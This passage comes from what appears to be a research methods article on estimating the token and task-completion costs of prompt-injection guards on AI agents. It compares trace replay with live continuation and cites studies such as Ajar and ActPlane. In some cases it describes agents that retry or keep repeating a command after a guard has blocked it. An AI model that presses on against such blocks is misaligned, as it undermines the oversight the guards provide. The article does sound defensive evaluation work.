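| Finds another way to finish the user's task | Usually too low | Too low |
| Drops the attacker's task and finishes the user's | Too high, if the recorded agent did both | Too low |
| Gives up immediately | Usually too high | Slightly too low |

A replay that ends at the block gives a minimum for the defended run's total, because the live run also includes everything up to that point. If the replay continues through the remaining recorded events, its total may be higher or lower than the live run's.

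A replay can overestimate or underestimate the tokens used per completed task. If it counts a task as failed when the agent would have finished it in two more turns, it leaves out both the tokens for those turns and the completed task.

A comparison of Shavit's results with those for AgentDojo's tool filter suggests that agents adapt. In live runs, GPT-4o completed 69.7% of the benign tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it. Shavit's simplest version, which also restricts the agent to a list of tools chosen by an LLM, had an estimated completion rate of 60.1% in the replay. This gap does not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the two tool lists differ and an agent that never had a tool may behave differently from one that is refused its use partway through a task.

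Shavit also built a live version and tested it with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. Without any defence, the agent ignored the injection in all 20 attacked runs. Shavit didn't run the defended versions because there were no successful attacks to prevent. That makes sense for a study of security, but benign runs with the guard on would have shown how the agent reacts to false alarms. In ordinary use, where attacks are rare, those reactions probably account for most of the disruption to the agent's behaviour.

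### One recorded order out of several

A single recording can also miss a block that would happen in other runs of the same task. Suppose the user asks an agent to update a rent payment according to a letter from the landlord. The agent has to read the letter and list the scheduled payments, in either order, before it makes the change. A guard that revises its rules during a run may allow the update after one order and refuse it after the other.

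*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. It presents a defence with individual tool calls at different points in a task and records which ones the defence allows. It starts from the benchmark's reference solution and treats one call as dependent on another if its arguments contain a value that the other returned. It then runs the other orders that these dependencies allow, up to a limit per task, and keeps those that produce no errors. At each point in these orders, it presents the defence with the calls that the task still needs.

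Of the five defences tested, only Progent allowed a call at one point and refused the same call at another. It did so for 16 calls when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its rules and for three when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The other four could not have done this in the test. Three of them give verdicts that don't depend on earlier steps, and Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Code's Auto mode no history to read. Some of Progent's reversals may be random, since its verdicts agreed only 92.5% to 95.3% of the time when Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with identical input.

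Ajar doesn't measure time, tokens or money, but a reversal can affect all three. Suppose the recorded run uses the order that the guard allows, while half of live runs use the other order and need one extra turn. In the six-turn example, that turn takes 5,000 input tokens, so the replay misses an average of 2,500 per run. Replaying the same trace 100 times would not reduce this error. Recording the undefended agent several times on each task would reveal both orders.

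Sharma and colleagues also ran live agents on the benign tasks with and without each defence. The next table compares those runs with Ajar's verdicts, using the results with Sonnet 5. It leaves out Auto mode, for which they don't report how many tasks had a necessary call refused.

| Defence | Tasks on which it refused at least one necessary call in Ajar | Change in tasks completed live |
|---|---|---|
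| Permission Assistant | 11% | −11 percentage points |
| Progent | 24% | None |
| AC4A | 49% | −35 percentage points |
| CaMeL | 60% | −22 percentage points |

Progent and CaMeL lost far fewer tasks than they would have if every refusal of a necessary call had made the task fail. Some agents probably found another way to finish. The live runs may also have avoided some of the refusals, because Ajar scored Progent at the earliest point where each call could come up, and a live agent might make the call later. The completion rates don't measure how many extra turns the agents took.

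### Replay followed by live continuation

To include the agent's reaction, a researcher can replay a run up to the divergence point and let the agent continue live from there. For a guard, the procedure has five steps:

1. Record several undefended runs of each task.
2. Replay each run through the guard until its first block or edit. If there is none, the replay already gives the guard's cost on that run.
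3. At the first block or edit, restore the tools and files to their state at that moment, give the agent the guard's response, and let it continue live with the guard on. Repeat this several times.
4. As a control, continue several times from the same moment without the guard.
5. Add the guard's cost before the divergence to its average cost afterwards, then add the difference between the agent's average costs in the two sets of continuations.

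Until the guard first intervenes, a guarded agent behaves like an unguarded one, so the opening steps in the undefended recordings occur as often as they would in guarded runs. This is no longer true if the prompt tells the agent about the guard. With a tool filter or a defence-trained model, guarded and unguarded runs can diverge at the first model call. There is then nothing to replay, and the procedure becomes an ordinary comparison of live runs.

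The control in step 4 is necessary because the end of the recorded run is only one of many ways the agent might have continued. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which looks for the causes of agent failures, uses such a control. It replaces one recorded action and lets the agent continue, then does the same with the original action left in place. The second set of runs includes the effects of restarting the agent and of random variation, so subtracting its results removes both. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one search result, continues from there, and attributes every later difference to the deletion. This attribution would be safe only if the agent always continued the same way when nothing was deleted.

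The restored state has to include everything that could affect what happens next. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) gives this as the condition for an exact rerun and lists tool results, memory contents and routing decisions among the things to record. "Exact" here means that each possible continuation has the right probability, so two reruns can still differ.

Restoring the state from the wrong moment can create a situation that could never occur. Suppose the recorded agent made a payment that the guard would have blocked. If the researcher restores the state from the end of that turn and only edits the history, the agent reads that the guard refused the payment, but the account shows the money is gone. The agent may then take extra turns to investigate, and those turns would be counted as overhead from the guard. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*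 (2026) explains that measuring the total effect here requires starting before the event.

Several systems check the replayed part before they use it. *ReplayRCA* runs every recorded action again and requires each result to match byte for byte. *Repair or Resample?* compares each call with its record and stops the replay at the first mismatch, while *StateGuard* (2026), which uses replay to create training data, discards the whole branch. For cost measurements, discarding mismatched runs could bias the average, because long runs have more chances to fail the check. Researchers should report how many runs they discarded and how long those runs were.

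Zheng and colleagues used a version of the mixed design to test whether agents comply with ActPlane's rules. They replayed 190 recorded traces, five for each of 38 rules, and let the agent continue for up to five more tool steps. Three of the five traces for each rule contained a violation. ActPlane normally explains which rule the agent broke and how to comply. With that explanation, the agent complied in 97.7% of the cases that ActPlane detected, compared with 31.4% with a generic refusal. The two versions use the same enforcement code, so a replay that stopped at the block would have found almost no difference between them.

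The test didn't count tokens and would need changes before it could measure cost. A different model had written the traces, so the tested agent was continuing a history that it might not have produced itself. The limit of five steps is enough to check whether the agent corrects a violation, but it can cut off the rest of the task, such as fixing several failed tests after a blocked commit. The limit also stops an agent that is stuck repeating a forbidden command, which might continue much longer in real use.

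### A worked example

Suppose the example agent took six turns in the recorded run, and the 600-token guard would have blocked its tool call in turn four. The first four turns are the same with and without the guard. Over those turns, the agent uses 11,000 input tokens and the guard uses 2,400. The researcher then continues the run from the block five times, with the guard still on and each turn still adding 500 tokens to the history.

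| Continuation after the block | Further turns | Agent's tokens | Guard's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 1 | 4,000 | 600 |
| Finishes another way | 3 | 13,500 | 1,800 |
| Finishes another way | 3 | 13,500 | 1,800 |
| Retries, then finishes | 4 | 19,000 | 2,400 |
| Keeps retrying | 10 | 62,500 | 6,000 |
| Average | 4.2 | 22,500 | 2,520 |

In the five control continuations, the agent finishes in two more turns three times, in one turn once and in three turns once. It uses 8,600 tokens on average. The estimated effect of the guard on this run is therefore

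$$2{,}400+(22{,}500-8{,}600)+2{,}520=18{,}820\text{ tokens}.$$

The agent's first 11,000 tokens are the same in both cases, so they cancel out. A fixed-trace replay of all six turns would have given 3,600 tokens, which is what the guard itself used on the recorded run but less than a fifth of its total effect.

If the researcher stopped every continuation after five turns, the last one would use 25,000 agent tokens instead of 62,500. The estimate would fall by 43% to 10,720, although the limit affects only one continuation in five. Without a limit, that continuation makes the estimate very uncertain, with a standard error of about 11,300 tokens. Reducing the standard error to 2,000 would take around 160 continuations after the block. A deployed agent usually has a turn limit, and using the same limit in the test would keep long runs in the sample while preventing them from continuing indefinitely.

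The uncertainty matters less if blocks are rare. Suppose the guard would block a call in ten of 100 recorded benign runs, with the same average effect each time, and would leave the other 90 runs at six turns. The average effect is then

$$0.9\times3{,}600+0.1\times18{,}820\approx5{,}100\text{ tokens per run}.$$

With five continuations of each kind for each of the ten blocked runs, random variation in the continuations gives this average a standard error of about 360 tokens. If token use has a CV of 30%, comparing 100 guarded live runs with 100 unguarded ones on the same tasks would give a standard error of about 830 tokens from ordinary variation alone. The mixed design is more precise here because the 90 unblocked runs add no random variation. It needs only 100 short continuations besides the 100 recordings.
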